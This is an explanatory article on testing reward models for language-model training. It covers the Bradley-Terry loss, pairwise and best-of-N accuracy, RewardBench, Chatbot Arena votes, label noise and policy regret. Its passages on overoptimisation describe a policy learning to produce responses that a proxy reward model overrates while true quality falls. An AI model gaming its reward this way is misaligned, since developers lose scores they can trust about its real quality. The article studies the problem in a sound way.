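# Evaluating reward models for consistency, robustness and safety

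## What a reward model is and how its scores are tested

A reward model judges text written by a language model. Given a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and the language model's response, it either scores the response or picks the best of several. Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than developers can afford to buy from people, so they collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to imitate them.

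The language model then learns from the scores, so it can pick up the reward model's errors. For years, few outsiders could check for these errors. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that finished language models were heavily scrutinized, but developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. The number of published tests began to grow in 2024.

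### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) follows the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, which runs roughly as follows.

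Developers start with a language model trained to continue text from the internet. Such a model may respond to a question with more internet-style text instead of an answer, so they first train it on examples of questions with good answers. They then sample two or more responses to each of many prompts and ask people which they prefer. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. They train the reward model on these pairs, usually starting from a copy of the language model.

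In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The literature on reward models calls the language model the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the thing being trained. Training usually also penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

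Reward models can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair records which response someone liked better and leaves out by how much. To get from such comparisons to a numerical score, most developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If the reward model gives responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

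$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.0}$ about 2.72, and the formula gives 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the first response.

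Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the person in the example chose the response with score 2.0, the loss is about 0.31, and a wider gap between the two scores would make it smaller. If the person chose the other response, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

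Both formulas use only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so a score of 2.0 by itself doesn't show how good a response is. For this reason, tests of reward models mostly measure how the models rank responses.

The method also has a weakness that comes from its data. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of response that people always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases but overlook, and value at 0, in the other 60%. The second kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the first, so a reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly will rank it lower. That ranking would count as correct on a test set built from the same kind of comparison.

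### Scores, written judgements and step-by-step scorers

The reward model described so far is discriminative. It is a language model with a small added layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still classifies most conventional reward models as discriminative.

A generative reward model keeps a language model's ability to generate text. Developers give it instructions for judging, a prompt and one or more responses, and it writes an explanation followed by a verdict, such as the name of the better response or a rating. Many papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Some versions skip the explanation and use the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative models generalise better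 to unfamiliar data, and their written rationales make them easier to interpret. However, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* cites studies showing that these rationales can be unreliable even when the verdict is correct.

Whether discriminative or generative reward models judge better depends on the test and the models compared. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail on reward-model tests. The results in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) suggest a narrower gap. A discriminative model led with an average of 84.1, but two language-model judges followed at 82.1 and 80.5, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. A year earlier, the generative GPT-4o came first overall on the *RMB* test set (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

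Direct preference optimisation provides a reward without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and the change in a response's probability under the policy, relative to the policy's starting point, then serves as an implicit reward. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, report that implicit rewards are generally worse than explicit reward models for judging responses.

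For reasoning tasks, an outcome reward model estimates whether a solution arrives at the correct answer, while a process reward model scores each step. If a solution to an algebra problem contains two sign errors that cancel out, an outcome model will probably score it highly, but a process model should mark down both faulty lines. Training a process model requires a label for every step. Either a person judges each step, or developers estimate its quality by having a language model finish the solution many times from that step onwards and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues describe the human labels as expensive and the automatic ones as sometimes unsatisfactory. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that outcome models still dominated conventional practice.

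### Why test a reward model directly

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate that policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "ultimate test" but also "prohibitively expensive", because every candidate reward model needs its own training run and policy evaluation. Zhou and colleagues add that developers must repeat the process each time they update the reward model or the language model. Best-of-N sampling avoids the training, but somebody still has to judge the selected responses.

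Training a policy to test a reward model is expensive, and the outcome can be hard to interpret, because a poor policy may result from the training rather than the reward model. Casper and colleagues list the choice of algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of computation and various other settings among the things that can affect the outcome. If a developer trains one policy with each of two reward models and the first policy turns out worse, the first reward model may be worse, or the training settings may have suited the second better. To find out which, the developer would have to train several policies with each reward model, which multiplies a cost that was already too high.

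A direct test evaluates the reward model without training a policy. The tester collects prompts with responses whose correct ranking is already known, has the reward model score the responses, and counts how often the scores rank them correctly. The same collection can test any number of reward models, and the results don't depend on policy training settings. RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, works this way.

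A direct test of a reward model doesn't measure what developers care about, which is the quality of the policy trained with it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a reward model's job in training is to reward high-quality responses, which involves more than choosing the better of two. A high test score is useful to a developer only to the extent that it predicts a good policy, and experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

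### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. For $M$ pairs,

$$\text{Pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random scores earn 50%. Test designers have to decide what to do with ties, and *IdeaReward* (2026), a test of models that judge research ideas, gives them half a point. The size of the gap plays no part: scores of 2.0 and 1.0 count for exactly as much as 1.01 and 1.00.

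Best-of-N accuracy uses longer lists. Each item has one best response and several rivals, and the reward model passes only if it ranks the best response above every one of them. With $P_i$ rivals in item $i$, Zhou and colleagues write this as a product:

$$\text{Best-of-}N\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \prod_{j=1}^{P_i} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{best}}) > r(x_i, y_{ij}^{\text{rival}})\big]$$

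A single zero makes the product zero. The reward model might score four responses, of which A is the best, as follows.

| Response | Score | A ranked above it? |
|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 2.0 | |
| B | 1.4 | yes |
| C | 0.3 | yes |
| D | 2.1 | no |

The reward model gets two out of three right if this example is scored as three preference pairs, but it fails if the example is scored as one best-of-four item. The stricter best-of-four scoring fits how developers use the scores, because best-of-N sampling over these four responses would have given the user D.

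The chance baseline is also lower, at 25%, because a model that assigns scores at random ranks A first one time in four. Malik and colleagues, who pair one chosen response with three rejected ones in most of their test, value the lower baseline because it leaves more room for improvement and makes low scores easier to distinguish from guessing. The 25% figure assumes that A has a single score, used in all three comparisons. A generative judge that compares A with each rival separately, and picks at random each time, would pass only one time in eight.

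Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a pairwise accuracy of 0.815 on prompts that test helpfulness, but only 0.639 on the stricter best-of-N measure. On prompts that test harmlessness, InternLM2-20B-Reward and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar pairwise accuracies of 0.670 and 0.661, but their best-of-N accuracies were 0.499 and 0.299. Part of Gemini's drop may be due to the separate comparisons that the test requires of generative judges. This cannot explain the whole drop, since GPT-4o went through the same procedure on the same prompts and fell only from 0.814 to 0.682.

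### Consistency, robustness and safety

Accuracy is how often a reward model is right, but this definition doesn't specify what the test items should contain. Zhong and colleagues group the existing tests under three aspects.

One scheme for evaluating reward models covers consistency, robustness and safety. Consistency includes agreement with human preferences, which is tested by whether the reward model can tell chosen responses from rejected ones, or correct ones from incorrect ones. It also includes agreement with policy models, which covers studies of how well test results correlate with the downstream performance of language models. Robustness means that a reward model should stay consistent across experimental settings and tasks. Safety covers the ability to tell safe responses from unsafe ones and the trade-off between being helpful and being harmless.

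These aspects overlap. The survey describes the safety tests as similar to those for consistency, and many of them consist of preference pairs with a safe and an unsafe response. Robustness requires a reward model to ignore some small changes and react to others. One study tests the first ability by rewriting the prompts of a test set and measuring how much the results change. Another tests the second by checking whether process reward models notice subtle conditions and deceptive steps in a chain of reasoning. A single robustness score would not show which of the two abilities a model lacked.

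The term "consistency" causes more confusion, because the literature uses it in a sense that the survey's definition leaves out. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, call a reward model consistent if its scores adapt when the meaning of the prompt changes. In one of their examples, two nearly identical questions ask for the primary colours, one in subtractive colour models and the other in additive ones. "Red, green and blue" answers only the additive question, so a consistent reward model should score it higher for that question.

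The three senses need separate names. Human agreement is the match between a reward model's rankings and those of people. Policy agreement covers both whether a reward model's test results track the quality of policies trained with it and how well it judges a given policy's own responses. Prompt sensitivity is what Shen and colleagues measure. *RMGAP* (2026) reports a "ranking consistency" that would be better called stability. It is close to the opposite of prompt sensitivity, since it checks whether the ranking of four responses stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased without changing its meaning.

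A reward model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares two responses to the same prompt, so, as Shen and colleagues observe, standard training teaches a reward model to rank responses but not prompts. A test of human agreement built from ordinary preference pairs doesn't measure how the model ranks prompts either.

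## Agreement with human preferences

To measure how well a reward model agrees with human preferences, testers need pairs or longer lists of responses, with labels that show which response is better. The labels come from votes, experts, other AI models and programs that check answers. The same score can mean different things depending on where the labels came from.

### Where the labels come from

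The most direct label of human preference is a vote, where a user reads two responses and picks the one they prefer, without having to explain why. Votes reflect what ordinary users want, but a user may pick a well-written answer without noticing that it is wrong.

An expert label means that someone who understands the subject, often one of the researchers, has confirmed that the rejected response contains a definite fault, such as a bug or a false statement. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs of this kind for RewardBench. They think a good reward model should always choose an answer that is verifiably better.

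Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label their test set, RMB, and asked people to check a sample. For each prompt, the model first listed up to five features that a good response should have, then rated every response from 1 to 5 by how many of those features it had. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different ratings, but left out pairs whose ratings differed by 2.5 points or more because they would be too easy.

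For some prompts, a program can check whether a response is correct. Frick and colleagues collected 2,555 such prompts from public tests of maths, coding and other subjects, with 32 responses to each, and marked every response right or wrong. Using these marks as preferences requires assuming that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That is plausible for code, but Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference do not always coincide.

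### RewardBench

The first version of RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 preference pairs in four sections. Lambert and colleagues took most of the prompts and responses from existing tests of language models.

The 358 pairs in the Chat section mostly compare a strong language model's response with a weak one's. In 100 of them, for example, GPT-4 Turbo is paired with Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. The 456 pairs in Chat Hard are more closely matched. Some contain two responses with similar ratings, and in others the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different question. The 1,431 pairs in the Reasoning section contrast working code with buggy code, and human-written maths solutions with a language model's incorrect ones. The 740 pairs in the Safety section test whether reward models prefer refusals when they are appropriate.

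Lambert and colleagues calculated each model's overall score by averaging its section scores and, at half weight, its average score on four older test sets built largely from people's preferences. The leading open model in their 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 97.3 on Reasoning but only 76.8 on Chat Hard. Another model scored 99.4 on Chat, so that section had almost no room for improvement from the start. None of the top 20 open models averaged more than 75.3 on the older test sets. Lambert and colleagues write that annotator disagreement limits accuracy on some of these sets to between 60% and 70%.

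Frick and colleagues object to tests that plant errors in the rejected responses, because planted errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes in training. The maths pairs in RewardBench have a related weakness, because people wrote the chosen solutions and a language model wrote the rejected ones. A reward model might be able to tell them apart by style, without checking the maths.

### RewardBench 2

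Malik and colleagues built the successor, RewardBench 2, mainly from new prompts. Many earlier tests of reward models reused prompts from public evaluations of language models, which makes it hard to know whether a reward model that does well on both the test and the evaluation has learned to judge responses or has seen the material before. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots and agreed to share. Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts against twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap.

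RewardBench 2 also favors verifiable correctness over votes, arguing that votes turn subjective preferences into training targets. The final set has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses.

| Domain | Prompts | Basis for the labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate | 87.2 |
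| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Majority answer of several language models, then a manual check | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rubrics, then a manual check | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Rejected responses answer an altered version of the prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers wrote the questions and answers with help from AI | 90.6 |

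Five of the leading models in the 2025 paper had the best score in at least one domain. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 84.1, but came first only in precise instruction following and Focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at Math, but its 80.5 on Focus was the lowest among the leading models. The average gives each domain the same weight regardless of how many prompts it has, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

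Some of RewardBench 2's labels deserve more trust than others because they were checked more thoroughly. For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues drew all four responses to a prompt from the same language model. Using different models would have meant comparing a poor response that obeys the constraint with a good one that ignores it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher. They then checked every item by hand. For Factuality, they discarded the items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about the labels, about 30% of the total, and spot-checked the others. For Focus, they verified the method for producing bad responses but not every response. Nobody confirmed the labels one by one in Factuality and Focus, which together contain just over half of the benchmark's prompts.

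Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Part of the drop is due to the best-of-four format, in which random guessing scores lower. The questions are also harder.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Frick and colleagues instead collected votes for their test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It includes 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 language models and more than 121 languages, although over half of the prompts are in English. Frick and colleagues chose popular models already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback because they expected the responses to be harder to tell apart than those of weaker models. They removed personal information and potentially harmful conversations.

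They measure agreement with these votes in two ways. The first is pairwise accuracy, excluding comparisons that users called a tie. The second is the rank correlation between two rankings of the 20 language models, one based on each reward model's choices and the other on the users' votes. A correlation of 100 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship.

| Judge | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation |
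|---|---|---|
| Group of language-model judges | 68.6 | 96.5 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.7 | 97.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9 | 81.2 |

The most accurate judge disagreed with almost a third of the votes but ranked the language models nearly as the users did. This is possible because each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so many errors in a model's favour are cancelled out by errors against it. The ranking can still be wrong if a judge's errors always favour the same model.

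The two measures suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know which of two chatbots users will like better needs the ranking. In training, a policy learns from the scores of individual responses, so accuracy on single items should matter more. Frick and colleagues' training experiment supports this.

Reward models that do well on verified correctness usually also do well on votes. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on both RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes, and found a correlation of 0.89. However, three of the 17 were deliberately bad models, trained on preference pairs with the labels reversed. Without these three, the published scores correlate at only about 0.46. The other 14 models range from 49.8 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2, but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on the votes. RewardBench 2 scores are therefore little help in predicting which of several decent reward models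 agrees best with Chatbot Arena's users.

### The ceiling set by noisy labels

One reason why scores on votes are so low and so close together is that some votes are mistakes. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and that the wrong labels fall at random. A reward model that picks the truly better response with probability $a$ can match a label in two ways. It may be right about a pair with a correct label, which happens with probability $a(1-e)$, or wrong about a pair with a wrong label, which happens with probability $(1-a)e$. Its measured accuracy is

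$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

| True accuracy | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 65% |

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75%. The wrong labels also halve the measured difference in accuracy between any two reward models, so a tester needs roughly four times as many pairs to be equally sure which is better.

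A tester can't calculate the true accuracy from a score without knowing $e$. The top accuracy on the PPE votes, 68.6%, would correspond to a true accuracy of about 77% if 15% of the votes were wrong, and about 87% if 25% were. The tester would need votes from several people on the same pair to choose between these estimates. Random mistakes affect the ranking of language models less, because they pull every language model's win rate towards 50% but leave the order unchanged as long as fewer than half of the votes are wrong.

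A reward model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, though researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the ceiling. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability $p$, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement of 70% implies that $p$ is about 0.82, so a perfect reward model would match one annotator's labels 82% of the time.

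### When people dispute the labels

Zhou and colleagues tested how well people agree with the labels of RMB and RewardBench. Three annotators, all undergraduate or graduate students, had to choose one response from each of 200 randomly drawn pairs. On helpfulness, they matched 75.4% of RMB's labels and 74.8% of RewardBench's. They matched 72.4% of the labels in RewardBench's Chat Hard section. They agreed more often with the harmlessness labels, matching 78.0% of RMB's and 89.1% of RewardBench's. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by several percentage points.

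The annotators disagreed with a quarter of RewardBench's helpfulness labels, yet 12 of the top 20 open models in the RewardBench paper scored over 95% on Chat. If the annotators were always right, no reward model could score much above 75% on the helpfulness labels unless it reproduced the labels' errors.

The annotators also made mistakes, which explains part of the disagreement. They agreed with each other on only 70% of the helpfulness judgements, as would be expected if each were right about 82% of the time. Such annotators would match about 75% of the labels if roughly 89% of the labels were correct. If Zhou and colleagues compared the labels with the majority vote of the three annotators, rather than with each one separately, the estimated share of correct labels drops to 80%. The students may also have missed faults that some of RewardBench's labels depend on, such as a small bug in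 a program.

Random errors in 11% to 20% of the labels would keep even a perfect reward model's accuracy below 90%. The Chat labels may contain fewer errors than the rest, since the two responses in many of the pairs differ so much in quality. But the scores may also be high because the labels follow a pattern that reward models can learn. When a pair compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a reward model can do very well by recognising which response comes from the stronger model. People who read the two responses without knowing the source will sometimes prefer the weaker model's, and the test counts that choice as wrong.

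Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves, and suggest such tuning as a possible reason.

A reward model that scores 95% on such a test can tell clearly good chat responses from clearly bad ones, but it doesn't necessarily agree with people 95% of the time. Once a model matches the labels more often than people do, further gains mean that it fits the testers' labeling method more closely, which may or may not bring it closer to what people want. ArmoRM had already passed this point on Chat Hard, where it scored 76.8 and the annotators scored 72.4.

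Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of doubtful labels. They had two large language models each judge every pair ten times, and measured confidence as the share of the 20 verdicts that went to the more popular response. Human annotators agreed with each other more often on high-confidence pairs, 79% of the time where confidence was above 0.9 compared with 66% where it was below 0.7. But giving the confident pairs more weight did not make RMB better at predicting how well reward models select responses in practice. They suspect that the weighting favours pairs that large models find easy, which makes the test easier.

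### Several equally good answers

Some disagreement arises because both responses are equally good. Zhou and colleagues did not let their annotators declare a tie, so two people comparing equally good responses would agree only half the time, even if neither made a mistake. Frick and colleagues avoid this by dropping ties, but their test therefore cannot show whether a reward model can detect them.

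The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests this directly. Each of its 102 questions has several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow", and the reward model scores a list of correct and incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues combine two criteria. The first is accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. The second compares the gap between correct and incorrect answers with the spread among the correct ones. They describe this margin rule in words. If $C$ is the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the natural way to write it is

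$$\min_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \max_{w \in W} r(x,w) \;>\; \max_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \min_{c \in C} r(x,c)$$

Two reward models might score four answers to the rainbow question like this:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Violet | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Both models meet the accuracy criterion. Model 1 also satisfies the margin rule, because the gap between violet and brown is 1.6 and the spread among the correct answers is 0.4. Model 2 fails it, with a gap of 0.3 and a spread of 3.5. A policy trained with Model 2 would gain far more by switching from "violet" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "violet". It would learn to answer "red" every time, and would get little extra reward for avoiding the wrong answer.

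The best reward model overall scored 81.2 on Ties, compared with 90.6 for LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language-model judge. Training data can greatly affect Ties scores. Malik and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the best model trained on one collection of preference pairs scored 62.4, the best trained on another scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6.

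Judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 have the opposite problem. Malik and colleagues found that these judges often give several responses the same rating. This does no harm if the responses are equally good, but in the other domains only one of the four is correct, and a judge that gives it the same rating as a wrong one gets half a point.

### People who want different things

People can also disagree because their preferences differ. Suppose 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones, and the responses in a test differ only in length. A reward model that always favours the short answer will match 60% of the votes, which is the most any reward model can achieve without information about the voter. In the formula for noisy labels, this looks the same as a test with 40% wrong labels, although nobody made a mistake. To test whether a reward model can serve both groups, a tester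 has to give it some information about what the user wants.

*RMGAP* puts this information in the prompt. Its developers used seven language models to generate four responses to each of a set of ordinary prompts. The responses differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these has five levels, and any two responses to the same prompt are at least eight levels apart in total. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that would make that response the most suitable of the four. In one example, the original prompt is a question about what armed robbery is. The new prompt for a terse, formal response is a request for a precise legal definition, and the one for a long, chatty response is a request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. With two paraphrases of every new prompt, there are 13,164 prompts for 1,097 sets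 of responses.

In this design, favoring generally better responses does not help a reward model, because each response is the right choice for one prompt and a wrong choice for the other three. A reward model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pass 25% of the best-of-four items.

The best of the 24 reward models and judging methods in the study did only moderately better than that. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a discriminative reward model, had the highest pairwise accuracy at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model that ranked all four responses at once, had the highest best-of-four accuracy at 49.27%. The two were almost equal on both measures, but when prompts were paraphrased, the Skywork model kept the same ranking across all three versions in 57.95% of cases and Qwen3-235B in only 16.34%.

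However, a reward model's rankings can stay the same when someone rephrases the user's wishes simply because those wishes have little effect on the rankings. Two policies trained with direct preference optimisation, used as implicit reward models, had a pairwise accuracy of about 55%, yet they kept their rankings in 56% to 59% of cases, about as often as the Skywork model.

Language models, not real users, wrote the prompts and responses in *RMGAP*, and people inspected a random 20% of the data. Because each prompt states or strongly implies the desired style, the test measures whether a reward model can follow a request, though real users often leave their preferences unstated.

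*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks at preferences that the prompt leaves out. It builds on an existing collection of questions about art, lifestyle and society, which includes each user's earlier questions and the points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that covers these points and a rejected response that avoids them.

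Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the user's own points, the chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 and the rejected ones 1.44 to 1.49, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues conclude that the responses differ only in how well they suit the user. This is slightly too strong, because the annotators also rated the rejected responses lower for general quality. On questions about society, the rejected responses averaged 4.30 for helpfulness and the chosen ones 4.97.

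Gemini 3 Flash again scored highest, with 75.94% on lifestyle questions and about 75% over the whole test. GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%, depending on the subject. When Gemini 3 Flash received the list of the user's points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The labels are therefore clear to a judge that is told what the user wants, although having written the responses may also have helped Gemini 3 Flash.

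In the main test, the reward models receive no information about the user because, Ma and colleagues explain, ordinary reward models aren't trained to use it. The main scores therefore measure how often a guess based on general preferences suits the user, not whether a reward model adapts to individuals. Such guesses are often right because many users want similar things, such as practical advice. Style may also help. A simple classifier that only counted common function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen response with 61% to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone is not enough, but several of the reward models had similar accuracy.

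Ma and colleagues also found that general-purpose reward models became less accurate when the user's earlier questions were added to the prompt. Accuracy returned to its original level, and often exceeded it, when a separate language model used those questions to predict what the user would want from the answer and passed only this prediction to the reward model. Reward models that Ma and colleagues had trained for personalisation could sometimes use the earlier questions directly. With one base model, the questions helped in 12 of 15 comparisons, but with a smaller one the results were mixed.

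Ma and colleagues present their test as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but their evidence is weak. They used six reward models for best-of-N sampling and for training, and compared the results with the test scores. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with only six models. The reward model with the lowest test scores, internlm2-1.8b, produced the second-best results in both experiments.

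## How well accuracy predicts the trained model

The comparison by Ma and colleagues used too few reward models to show whether a test score predicts the quality of the trained policy. Larger or better-controlled experiments have produced correlations from below zero to 0.87. Much of this variation comes from how the experimenters used the reward models, which ones they compared and how they judged the resulting policies.

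### Policy regret and overoptimisation

To measure what a policy loses through an imperfect reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of its responses. People can't rate millions of responses, so many experiments treat the score from a second reward model, called the golden reward, as the true quality. The reward model under test is called the proxy. These experiments show what happens when one scoring function stands in for another, but not whether either agrees with people.

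Policy regret is the golden reward that a policy misses because developers optimised it against the proxy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it as a share. If $J^*(\pi)$ is the average golden reward of the responses that policy $\pi$ writes, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max J^* - J^*(\pi)}{\max J^* - \min J^*}$$

The maximum and minimum cover all policies within a fixed distance of the starting policy. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the starting policy. A regret of 0 means no policy within that distance would do better, and a regret of 1 means none would do worse.

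Nobody can search through all those policies, so Wen and colleagues estimate the loss with a "normalised drop ratio". They optimise the same starting policy $\pi_0$ twice with identical settings, once against the proxy and once against the golden reward, and compare the gains:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J^*(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi_{\text{golden}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Suppose the starting policy has an average golden reward of 1.0, the policy optimised against the golden reward reaches 3.0, and the one optimised against the proxy reaches 2.5. The gains are 2.0 and 1.5, so the ratio is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75. Despite its name, a higher ratio means a smaller loss. A ratio of 1 means the policy optimised against the proxy did as well as the one optimised against the golden reward, and a ratio below 0 means it ended up worse than the starting policy.

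Overoptimisation causes much of this regret. The proxy score and the golden reward usually rise together at first, but the policy increasingly produces responses that the proxy overrates. A developer who sees only the proxy score won't notice when the golden reward starts to fall.

### Ten reward models, each treated as the truth

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each larger set of flips included the smaller ones, so the training sets with 10% and 25% of their labels flipped disagreed on 15% of the labels. They treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

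For each combination, they measured how often the proxy ranked RewardBench's responses in the same order as the golden reward model. They also optimised a policy on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts using best-of-N sampling with 1,280 responses per prompt and, separately, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

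The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak because proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different regrets. They also ranked the policy from the most accurate proxy against the other policies and averaged the reciprocal of its rank, which came to 0.63 for best-of-N sampling and 0.52 for PPO. This average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if it always produced the second best.

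PPO is harder to predict than best-of-N sampling because it changes the policy, while best-of-N only chooses among responses the policy already produces. A moderate penalty for drifting from the initial policy made PPO more predictable, raising the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, but the most accurate proxy then produced the best policy less often. The main experiment, which used the same reward models and also had no penalty, gave 0.61 rather than 0.48, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the difference comes from repeating the training run, chance alone can move these correlations by more than 0.1.

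Because real reward models differ in more than the number of wrong labels in their training data, Wen and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with reward models built on language models of different sizes, and then with ones trained on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted regret much less well when the amount of data varied, perhaps because those reward models were too similar. They also had publicly available reward models each pick the best of 32 responses, and had GPT-4o grade the picks. Higher RewardBench scores generally went with better grades, but the grades still differed between reward models with similar scores.

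### Which test responses predict best

During policy training, a reward model scores the policy's own responses, so accuracy on a test set of those responses might predict regret best. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of four language models, including the policy, and correlated accuracy on each set with regret.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
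| RewardBench's original pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
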